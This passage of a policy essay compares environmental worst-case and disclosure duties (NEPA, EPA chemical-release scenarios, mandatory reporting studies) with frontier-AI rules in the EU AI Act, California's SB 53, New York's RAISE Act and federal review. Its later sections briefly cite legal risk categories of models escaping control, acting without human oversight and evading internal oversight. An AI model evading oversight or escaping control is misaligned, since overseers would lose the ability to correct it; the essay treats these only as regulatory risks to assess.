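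The 1986 rule should have covered this case. Ixtoc was credible scientific evidence that a well could flow for months, and CEQ repeated in 2010 that agencies must treat unlikely catastrophes as foreseeable when such evidence exists. But the duty applied only to "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, and the MMS could avoid it by choosing a short list of past accidents. Critics of the rule had feared this weakness in its text. In the nuclear cases, opponents sued and judges examined the agency's reasons for dismissing a catastrophe, but nobody made the MMS defend its reasons before the Macondo well blew out.

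Other agencies could have objected during the reviews. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) blames several of them, including the Coast Guard and the EPA, for letting the MMS use "shoddy estimates" of a catastrophic spill.

The regulator, which the government had renamed and was reorganising, accepted CEQ's recommendation to analyse catastrophic spills even when they were unlikely. It did so mainly because the accident had disproved the assumption behind its earlier impact statements. In June 2010 it also withdrew a 2008 notice that had let companies submit less information, and required their plans to describe a blowout and a worst-case discharge. Later impact statements for lease sales in the Gulf included a separate analysis of a catastrophic spill.

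CEQ's review does not show that the 1978 rule would have prevented the disaster. A worst-case analysis might have brought BP's figure into the impact statement, where officials and the public could have compared it with the 10,000-barrel spills the MMS had considered, but the MMS could still have approved the drilling. The MMS might also have argued that the old rule did not apply, because the agency did not think it was missing any critical information.

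### Worst-case duties on companies

BP had calculated a worst case because a different law, the Oil Pollution Act, required it. Congress passed the act in August 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill. It requires the owners of tankers, offshore wells and many onshore oil facilities to plan a response to a "worst case discharge" in bad weather. For a tanker, this means losing the entire cargo, as in the Sierra Club's Galveston Bay scenario. For a well or an onshore facility, it means the largest foreseeable discharge, which offshore drilling regulations define as the volume that could escape in a day from an uncontrolled blowout.

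Congress created a similar duty for chemicals in November 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act, partly in response to the Bhopal disaster. The EPA issued the main rule for its Risk Management Program in 1996. Under that rule, a company that holds more than a threshold amount of any of about 140 listed chemicals must submit a plan that includes a "worst-case release scenario". It must also estimate how many people live within the affected distance.

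Both laws use a prescribed scenario, a worst case whose assumptions the regulator or Congress sets in advance. The EPA prescribes the following for gases.

| Assumption | Toxic gas | Flammable gas |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The most that any one vessel or pipe holds | The same |
| Release | All of it escapes within 10 minutes | All of it forms a cloud and explodes |
| Weather | Wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which keep the gas concentrated | Not needed for the blast calculation |
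| Where the harm zone ends | A concentration that the EPA sets for each chemical | A pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows |

A company can assume a smaller quantity if it has written limits on how full the vessel may be. It can count passive protection, such as a wall around a tank, but not sprinklers or valves that need power or a person to work them. It can assume milder weather only if local records show that the prescribed conditions did not occur in the previous three years.

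### Two distance calculations

Suppose a waterworks keeps two one-ton cylinders of chlorine. The rule requires a scenario for the largest single vessel, so the analysis covers one cylinder. If 2,000 pounds escape in 10 minutes, the release rate is 200 pounds a minute. A table in the EPA's guidance converts this rate to a distance of 3.0 miles in open country, or 1.3 miles in a town, where buildings stir the air and dilute the gas. The waterworks draws a circle with that radius and counts the residents inside it. In a real accident the wind would carry the gas in one direction, so most people in the circle would not be exposed, but nobody can predict which ones.

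For a flammable gas, the guidance gives a formula based on an equivalent quantity of TNT:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres and W is the weight of the gas in kilograms. H is the energy released by burning a kilogram of the gas, divided by the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The factor of 0.1 means that 10% of the energy goes into the blast, and 17 is the constant for a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch.

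Take a tank holding 100,000 pounds of propane, or 45,359 kilograms. Propane releases 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram and TNT 4,680, so H is 9.9. The calculation runs as follows:

1. 0.1 × 45,359 × 9.9 gives about 44,900 kilograms of TNT.
2. The cube root of 44,900 is about 35.5.
3. 17 × 35.5 gives about 604 metres, or just under 0.4 miles.

If the company never filled the tank more than halfway, the distance would fall to about 480 metres. Halving the quantity shortens the distance by only a fifth but shrinks the area of the circle by 37%, and the number of people at risk falls by roughly the same proportion.

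### Why the objections of 1986 do not apply

CEQ's first complaint was that an analyst can always make a worst case worse. Under the EPA's rule for chemical plants, the vessel's capacity sets a limit, and analysts do not have to consider a second tank failing during an earthquake. CEQ also complained that risk experts had no method for worst-case analysis. The EPA provides one, and two competent engineers who start with the same tank should get almost the same estimate of how far the harm could reach. They can do so in hours, which answers much of the complaint about cost. The complaint about credible evidence is also weak here, because chemists know how toxic chlorine is and how much energy propane contains.

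The prescribed scenario also avoids arguments about probability. Companies do not have to estimate how likely a tank is to burst, because the scenario is meant to help people prepare for the accident, not to decide whether to allow the plant. Fire departments and hospitals can plan if they know how far the harm could reach and how many people live within that distance, even if nobody knows the odds. Most companies must also describe at least one accident that is more likely than the worst case.

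Unlike the worst case under the 1978 rule, this result affects the company's legal obligations. If nobody lives or gathers within the worst-case distance, and the process has had no serious accident in five years, the company usually faces much lighter safety requirements. This gives the company a reason to store less of a chemical or to keep the chemical farther from neighbours.

A company may prepare a plan that it cannot carry out. BP claimed in its plan that it could respond to a spill of 300,000 barrels a day. The Macondo well released about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak, roughly a fifth of that, and the oil still spread across the Gulf. The Oil Pollution Act requires companies to plan for the worst case only "to the maximum extent practicable". A regulator that checks the size of the scenario but never tests the response may learn little about what the company can do.

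Prescribed scenarios also miss hazards that the regulator has not listed. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The company had filed a plan with the EPA for a leak of ammonia gas, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list. The chemical's dangers were well known, so the EPA could have listed it. Some abilities of a new AI model could be hazards that nobody understands yet, and a regulator would have no reliable quantity or distance to prescribe for them.

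### Who may read the scenarios

The first chemical plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA had intended to put them on the internet. The FBI and other agencies warned that a searchable national list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress exempted the worst-case scenarios from freedom of information requests for at least a year and told the government to weigh the security risk against the benefits of disclosure.

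A year later, the EPA and the Department of Justice issued rules that let people read the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors may take notes but may not copy the documents. They can see the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, and for any facilities in the area where they live or work. Officials who disclose more than the rules allow can face criminal penalties, but a company may publish its own scenario. Congress also required companies to hold public meetings about their plans, though some small businesses could post a summary instead.

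These limits are a compromise that the NRC did not offer at Diablo Canyon. A resident can find out how far a chlorine release might reach, while someone looking for the most dangerous plant in the country has to work slowly and in person. But the limits make it harder for researchers and journalists to compare plants, and few residents will travel to a reading room. The arrangement works partly because knowing the distance is more useful to neighbours than to an attacker, who would also need to know how to breach the tank. A reading room would give less protection if describing a hazard also explained how to cause it.

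Both worst-case duties come from statutes, so CEQ's removal of its regulations in 2025 did not affect them. The EPA tightened the chemical rule's accident-prevention requirements in 2017, reversed most of the changes in 2019, and tightened the requirements again in March 2024, adding independent audits after some accidents and studies of safer technology at certain plants. The 2024 changes did not alter the quantity, release time or weather that the EPA set for the worst-case scenario in 1996. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 changes.

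## Whether published assessments change decisions: evidence from agencies and companies

Unlike the EPA's chemical rule, a purely procedural duty does not reward a milder worst case. It can change a decision only through the work of assessment or through what people do with the result. The Supreme Court assumed in *Robertson* that NEPA's procedures would almost always influence agencies.

A duty to assess and disclose could change decisions in three ways. The first is learning, in which the people who write the assessment discover something and change their plans. The second is pressure, in which neighbours, workers, investors or journalists read the assessment and make the harmful option less attractive to those responsible. The third is enforcement, in which a court or regulator uses the assessment to stop, delay or penalise a project. Learning requires an assessor willing to act on bad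 news, pressure requires readers with some power over the assessor, and enforcement requires an authority with a standard to apply. The three can reinforce one another. For example, a manager is more likely to listen to a staff biologist if ignoring the biologist could lead to losing a lawsuit.

### How impact statements influence agencies

Early writers on NEPA disagreed about which route mattered most. In a chapter of Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the political scientist Paul Culhane sorts them into three camps. Some credited the scientific analysis in the impact statements, some the environmentally minded officials whom NEPA brought into the agencies, and some public scrutiny. He places Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) with those who credited the officials. But Taylor, who studied the Army Corps of Engineers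 and the Forest Service, also argued that these officials gained influence partly because outside critics could challenge a poor statement in court, so his explanation depends on all three routes.

*Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service* (Ackerman 1990) traces twenty years of change at the agency and argues that NEPA accelerated a shift that other forces were also driving. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) credit impact assessment with forcing a hard look at projects and helping the affected parties coordinate. They also report the criticism that the model of decision-making usually used in impact assessment is unrealistic because it ignores politics. Histories like these can show that agencies changed after 1970, but not how much they would have changed without NEPA. The law covered every federal agency from the start, so researchers have no unaffected agencies to use as a comparison.

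They also miss most of what happens before publication. Suppose an agency's staff sketch 100 projects, and early environmental work leads them to drop 10 and redesign 30 before the public sees anything. The agency publishes statements for the remaining 90, and five of the other 60 projects change between the draft and the final decision. A researcher who compares the published documents will find an effect in 5 of 90 projects, or about 6%, when the true figure is 45 of 100. Researchers can also overstate the effect. Rising costs might have ended some of the 10 abandoned projects anyway, and an agency can put an extravagant option in its draft so that its real preference looks like a compromise. Researchers can see the cut in the Oregon herbicide programme only because it came after publication.

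### Did the forecasts come true?

Learning from an assessment improves an agency's decision only if the forecasts are roughly right. Culhane and his colleagues drew a random sample of 150 EISs filed between 1974 and 1978 and chose 29 for fieldwork. Those 29 contained 1,105 forecasts about the effects of dams, roads, power stations, public land plans and buildings. Fewer than a quarter included numbers, and almost two-thirds were purely verbal. Only one forecast gave a numerical probability.

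The team then checked 239 predicted effects against official records and interviews. It rated 65 of them as close to what happened and 15 as inconsistent with it. Another 64 were accurate mainly because they were vague. One forecast, in the statement on a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, was that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils, which could have been true whether enrolment at the local school fell or doubled.

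Some of the clearest errors concerned events outside the assessors' control. The Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a harbour channel near Boston by predicting that larger tankers would be able to call. After the work, the number of deep-draft ships fell from 30 to 50 a year to 15 to 25, because the power station that received most of them had closed. In Virginia, a 1977 statement on a new suburb said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a nearby firing range. In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets fired by a military police unit hit several of the suburb's houses and gardens.

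Forecasts on controversial subjects were the least accurate. On a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 2.29, against 2.80 for the whole sample, and the auditors rated none of them as close. Agencies did better on their promises to reduce harm, which averaged 3.28. An agency can control whether it keeps such a promise, and an auditor can usually establish whether it did.

Culhane warned that the data were uneven. Adequate figures existed for only 53% of the effects, and he concluded that agencies often knew too little about what their projects had done. The audit is also a weak test of forecasts about catastrophes, because the team aimed for five years of data after each project. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would almost certainly not have happened at any given site in that time.

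### Length, time and lawsuits

The best figures on NEPA's costs to agencies and developers cover full environmental impact statements (EISs), which are a small minority of reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation* estimates that about 1% of reviews are EISs, 5% are environmental assessments and 94% are categorical exclusions. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could not determine how many reviews agencies carry out each year.

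The main source on how long environmental impact statements take is the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 final statements. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, gives page counts. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) tracks federal appeals court decisions, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers appeals from 2013 to 2022.

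| Measure | Most recent figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of an EIS | 312 pages (2019) | 490 pages (2016) | R Street Institute |
| Median time from notice of intent to final EIS | 2.2 years (2024) | 3.6 years (2019) | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Statements finished within two years | 41% (2024) | 24% (2019) | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Appeals court opinions on NEPA | 32 (2025) | 26 (2024) | NAEP |
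| Appeals that agencies won | 72% (2025) | About 80% (2013–2022) | NAEP; Breakthrough Institute |

The page counts predate the limits that Congress set in 2023. The times include periods when work on a statement had stopped because a sponsor had paused the project or money had run out, and CEQ could not subtract those periods. Fifteen of the 1,903 statements took between 13 and 14 years, far longer than the median.

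Analysts disagree about how much of a project's total delay comes from NEPA. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, finds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, found an average of 4.2 years between the publication of an environmental document and the end of the appeal over it. That average covers only projects whose opponents or sponsors sued and then took the case to an appeals court, so it is weak evidence about the typical project.

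Large infrastructure attracts many more lawsuits than routine work. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* examined 355 major projects whose federal studies finished between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of those that needed an EIS in court, and 89% of the suits alleged a NEPA violation. Solar energy projects had the highest litigation rate, at nearly two-thirds. The law gives opponents the same power to challenge projects that would reduce pollution as projects that would cause it.

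In 2024, the law blog Legal Planet objected that the Breakthrough Institute had counted only appeals, while most NEPA suits begin in the district courts and many end there. *Collecting useful data on NEPA* called this a fatal weakness. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* then expanded the data to more than 1,400 cases from both district and appeals courts. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) called the new version better and more open about its limits, but said the policy recommendations ignored those limits.

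Agencies won a smaller share of cases in 2025 than one might expect after *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer to them. But the ruling came partway through the year, and with 32 opinions the gap between 72% and 80% is only two or three cases. Win rates are also a poor guide to whether the enforcement route works, though the Breakthrough Institute infers from them that lawsuits seldom change a review. An agency that expects a lawsuit may improve its statement or its project before anyone files one, then win in court because it has already made the change.

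### Water suppliers and their annual reports

Studies of companies and utilities can avoid some of these problems, because disclosure laws often apply only to organisations above a certain size or take effect on different dates in different states. Researchers can therefore compare changes in the affected organisations with changes in similar, unaffected ones over the same period.

Since the late 1990s, American water systems have had to produce an annual report for their customers that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. Systems that serve at least 10,000 people had to mail it. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that those that had to mail their reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%.

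*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the analysis to 46,900 systems across the country from 1990 to 2001. Systems serving more than 500 people had to publish their reports, for example in a local newspaper, so one comparison matched each of them with a similar system below that threshold. Before the rule, the larger systems averaged 0.127 health violations a year, or about one every eight years. Afterwards their average fell by 0.023 while that of the smaller systems rose slightly, a difference of 0.039. After statistical adjustment, the estimated overall reduction was about 33%, and it lasted for at least the four years observed.

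The smaller systems also had to write a report but only had to supply it on request, so the comparison is between publishing a report and keeping one available. It may understate the effect of having to write one at all.

Baker and colleagues think that learning is the most likely explanation. Households had little market power, because they cannot switch to another water company and drink only a few per cent of the water they buy. The response also did not vary with their income, education or politics, as it might have if complaints had driven it. But the systems had been reporting violations to the EPA for years, so they already knew about them. Managers may have looked harder for solutions because they knew that customers would receive the results, in which case the response would reflect both learning and pressure.

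Some of the improvement may also come from how systems test their water. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts systems from 1993 to 2003, found that some took extra samples to avoid violating the rule on coliform bacteria. For larger systems, the rule allowed up to 5% of a month's samples to test positive. A system with 3 positive results in 40 samples was at 7.5% and in violation. If it took another 20 samples and all were clean, it was at exactly 5% and had no violation to report, though the water was the same. Baker and colleagues could not test for this nationally because that would have required paper records from every system. They checked whether systems had reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create carcinogens, and found no sign that they had.

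### Investors, workers and neighbours

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides an unusually clean test of the effects of publication, because it required mining companies to repeat information that was already public. Mine operators were reporting injuries and safety citations to a federal mine-safety agency, which put them on its website. The act required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include the same records in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not registered.

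According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where three of the researchers worked, the change reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but also lowered productivity by 0.9%. When a company reported an "imminent danger order" to the SEC, mutual funds' ownership of its shares fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The researchers conclude that investors noticed the records once they appeared in documents investors already read. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that markets did not react to coal companies' safety disclosures. The disclosures could still have reduced injuries if managers expected a reaction, or if compiling the figures for a financial report brought them to the attention of senior executives.

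Workers can also apply pressure. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) could compare cases just above it with otherwise similar cases just below it. Johnson looked at how the press releases affected other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

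After a press release, those neighbours had 73% fewer violations. Johnson's 2017 draft reports a drop of 1.7 violations. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper, compares this with the 48% fall that typically follows an inspection of the workplace itself. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one release. Injuries also fell, but the improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers feared demands from their workers, because if they had simply become more afraid of inspectors, they should have responded in the other areas too.

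Unlike a self-assessment, the press releases reported violations that a government inspector had found and for which OSHA had already fined the company, so readers did not have to trust the company's account. Johnson's result is therefore stronger evidence for publicising verified failures than for asking companies to describe their own risks.

The study that comes closest to testing a self-reporting duty concerns fracking, in which operators inject fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas. From around 2010, many states made operators disclose the location of each new well and the chemicals they used in it. In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of water quality from 2006 to 2019. They tracked four salts common in fracking wastewater and compared river basins that had fracked wells with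 nearby basins that had none, before and after each state's rule.

Concentrations of the four salts fell by 9% to 14%, although the drop in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Salt levels usually spike between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well brings up the most wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22%. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells but did not produce less from those they drilled. They also had fewer spills, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more careful handling of wastewater.

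This is strong evidence because the outcome came from water monitoring, so operators could not improve it by changing what they reported, and because Bonetti and colleagues found no similar decline in basins with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. They also tested whether states adopted the rules in response to public anger, which could also have made operators more careful, and concluded that the timing was plausibly independent of that anger.

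Pressure on companies seems to explain much of the improvement in water quality. After the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in counties where publicly traded companies owned a larger share of the wells. It improved again when a central website made the disclosures easier to use.

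### When companies misreport

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires industrial plants to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year. Plants have reported large reductions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors, which did not always show a similar fall. A plant can reduce its reported emissions by installing new equipment or by changing how it estimates them, and neighbours who read the inventory cannot tell which it did.

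Errors can also exaggerate the danger. ProPublica, a news organisation, investigated reports of cancer-causing emissions in Portland and found that the inventory's alarming figures were wrong. But a study reported by Oil & Gas Watch compared refineries' official emissions of benzene, a carcinogen, with measurements at their fences and found under-reporting by as much as 28 times. That study concerned the EPA's wider emissions inventories, which also rely on companies' own estimates.

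The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* found the data 99% complete, meaning that nearly all the expected reports had arrived. That figure doesn't measure whether the reports were accurate. A regulator that checked only whether companies had filed would have missed every problem above.

### Do readers matter?

The best-known sceptics of mandatory disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argued that disclosure laws require too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to identify the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. Most people don't do this, and each new disclosure competes with the others for their attention. They were thinking mainly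 of loan terms, medical consent forms and similar documents that a person reads alone before making a choice.

The water reports partly support them. The Transparency Policy Project found that the reports had improved little in scope, quality or use over the years. Violations still fell, so a report can change behaviour even if few customers make good use of it. In the mining, workplace and fracking studies, the people who mattered were fund managers, union members and local campaigners, whose roles gave them a reason to read what most people ignored.

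Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil took a more conditional view in *Full Disclosure* (2007), arguing that transparency works when information becomes part of people's decision-making routines and companies notice and respond to the resulting change in behaviour. The mine-safety records fit this description well, because investors routinely used financial reports but not the agency's website.

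The evidence favours the conditional view, and the successful laws had several features in common.

| Condition | Drinking water | Mines | Workplaces | Fracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable measure | Violations of federal limits | Citations and injuries | Violations and penalties | Location and chemicals of each well |
| An audience able to act | Uncertain; perhaps the managers themselves | Investors | Workers, where unions were strong | Newspapers, campaigners and neighbours |
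| Repeated reporting | Every year | Every quarter, and after serious orders | After each large penalty | For each new well |
| Outside verification | Partial, through state regulators | Federal inspectors | Federal inspectors | Independent water tests |

An audience able to act is the condition with the best direct support, because Johnson's study and the one by Bonetti and colleagues both compared places with such an audience to places without one. The case for outside verification rests largely on the misreporting in the Toxics Release Inventory. The support for comparable measures and repeated reporting is more circumstantial, because researchers need regular, comparable figures to measure an effect and so rarely study disclosure laws that lack them. Those laws may fail, or they may work in ways that nobody has measured.

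### Forecasting something that has never happened

A company can count last year's violations, but it has no such record for catastrophes that have never happened. Two AI developers might both put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and mean quite different things by it. They would be slow to learn from experience if they were wrong. Suppose a developer gives that figure for each release, but the true chance is ten times higher, at 1 in 100. Fifty releases would still pass without a disaster about 61% of the time, compared with 95% if the developer were right.

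A prescribed scenario, like the one the EPA sets for a chlorine tank, would make forecasts easier to compare, but only for AI risks that people already understand, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Developers can easily repeat a forecast with every release, but repetition helps less than it did for water suppliers, whose yearly tests showed whether the previous year's repairs had worked. A second catastrophe forecast does not show whether the first was right, though readers could still learn something from changes in a developer's assumptions or a growing number of near misses.

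Outsiders can verify much of what goes into a forecast, but not the final probability. An independent auditor could establish whether a developer ran the tests it describes, reported its incidents and installed the safeguards it promised. Culhane's team was similarly able to check whether agencies had kept their promises, even where the agencies' forecasts were too vague to judge.

An assessment could also have readers who are able to act on it, but they would have to act much earlier. People who read about spills at one well could press the operator to take more care with the next. If the first accident is a catastrophe, they can respond only to the forecast. A regulator that can delay a release, an insurer or a large customer could act on a forecast. Members of the public are less likely to, because they would have to trust a number that nobody can check.

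Learning is the only route that can work even if no one else reads the assessment. Staff who have to write down how a disaster could happen may notice a missing safeguard, and they can fix it without knowing the exact probability. But they may also find the exercise inconvenient. The Virginia statement covered the firing range and public safety, yet it ruled out stray bullets in a single sentence.

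## What AI laws and bills require developers to assess

The first proposals to copy NEPA for software addressed the risk that it would treat people unfairly. In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments publish an "algorithmic impact statement", modelled on the EIS, before adopting software to predict crime. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Dillon Reisman and three colleagues at the AI Now Institute, extended the idea to all public agencies. Under this plan, an agency would assess an automated decision system before acquiring it and publish the assessment for comment. Outside researchers would study the system over time, and people could challenge a poor assessment.

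The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019, would similarly have required companies to assess software that helps decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a home. Congress did not pass it. In a 2021 article, Selbst warned that companies would shape such assessments to suit their own routines and interests, since only they know enough about their systems to do the work. He thought regulators could still learn from the documents how companies make decisions.

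Data may show within months that a lending program rejects one group of applicants far more often than another, but no such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Lawmakers who turned to frontier models therefore started instead from the safety policies that leading developers had begun to write for themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish such policies.

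### The European Union's acceptance test

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that put general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the market. A model is presumed to have such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

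The act leaves the method largely open, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies one. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, objecting that the Code went beyond the act, and so has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. A company that signs works through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
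2. It writes scenarios for how the model could cause each harm.
3. It tests the model and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words.
4. It compares the estimates with limits it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin for what it does not know.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
6. It reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

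The report must give the company's reasons for accepting the risks and explain its uncertainties about how people will use the model. The public receives a summary only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

The fifth step imposes a substantive duty, which NEPA never did. Under the 1978 rule, a gap in the evidence led to more analysis but did not count against the project. Under the Code, the safety margin means that a model just short of a danger limit should fail if testers may have missed some of its abilities. But developers set both the limit and the margin, so a developer with a strong reason to release could set them leniently.

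Companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to call on them to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and to fine them if they refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### California and New York

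California's legislature first passed a substantive rule, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, state bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed that September. Both states considered banning dangerous releases but settled on requiring developers to publish information.

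Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessment and the results. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

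| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Companies whose models have systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| When | Throughout development, with a report by the time of release | Before or at release; about every three months for internal use | Before or at release |
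| Which harms | Systemic risks, including the four that the Code names | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Much the same as California |
| What to say about uncertainty | Explain it and leave a safety margin | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Who sees the result | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public; a state emergency office for internal use | The public; a new state office oversees developers |
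| What follows from a bad result | A signatory may not proceed; the Commission can seek a restriction or recall | Nothing, unless the release breaks the developer's own framework | Nothing, unless the release breaks the developer's own framework |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

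SB 53 is largely procedural. Its main limit on releasing a model is the developer's own published framework, because the state can penalise the developer for breaking it. If the framework promises not to release a model above a certain level of danger, that promise is enforceable, but the developer can change it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. Alleged breaches of these laws have already raised the question of how far such promises bind.

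The public also has little chance to influence a release. SB 53 has no counterpart to the draft EIS, and a developer can publish its only report when it releases the model.

The word "foreseeable" may also cause problems, as it did before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Unlike CEQ's 1986 rule, SB 53 does not state that an improbable catastrophe can count as foreseeable, so a developer could argue that its duty does not cover harms that no model has yet caused.

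The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, objected in a joint letter to the Senate that transparency is not enough without binding standards. The letter asked for government rules and compulsory independent evaluation. The institute's argument is strong against a statute that prescribes particular tests, but it hardly applies to a duty to report gaps in knowledge.

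### Federal review in practice

At the federal level, an informal system of approval came before any law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a model, according to a summary for clients by the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two members of Congress, describes a 30-day review period.

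OpenAI's experience that summer suggests that a voluntary government request can strongly influence how a company releases a model. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the episode formalised a practice of government approval for frontier models.

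Nobody outside the government knows exactly what requirements a model has to meet. In June, House members asked what standards and evidence lay behind export controls on frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). In their letter, they asked which laws the administration was relying on and which officials made the decisions (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

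The administration has since added to these arrangements. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In October the White House unveiled its Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

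This is close to the reverse of NEPA. Officials can hold back a model they consider dangerous, but they have published no assessment that outsiders could examine or challenge. The practice may well stop a bad release, but the public cannot tell whether a decision was sound or arbitrary.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Two days after the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main duty resembles California's. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

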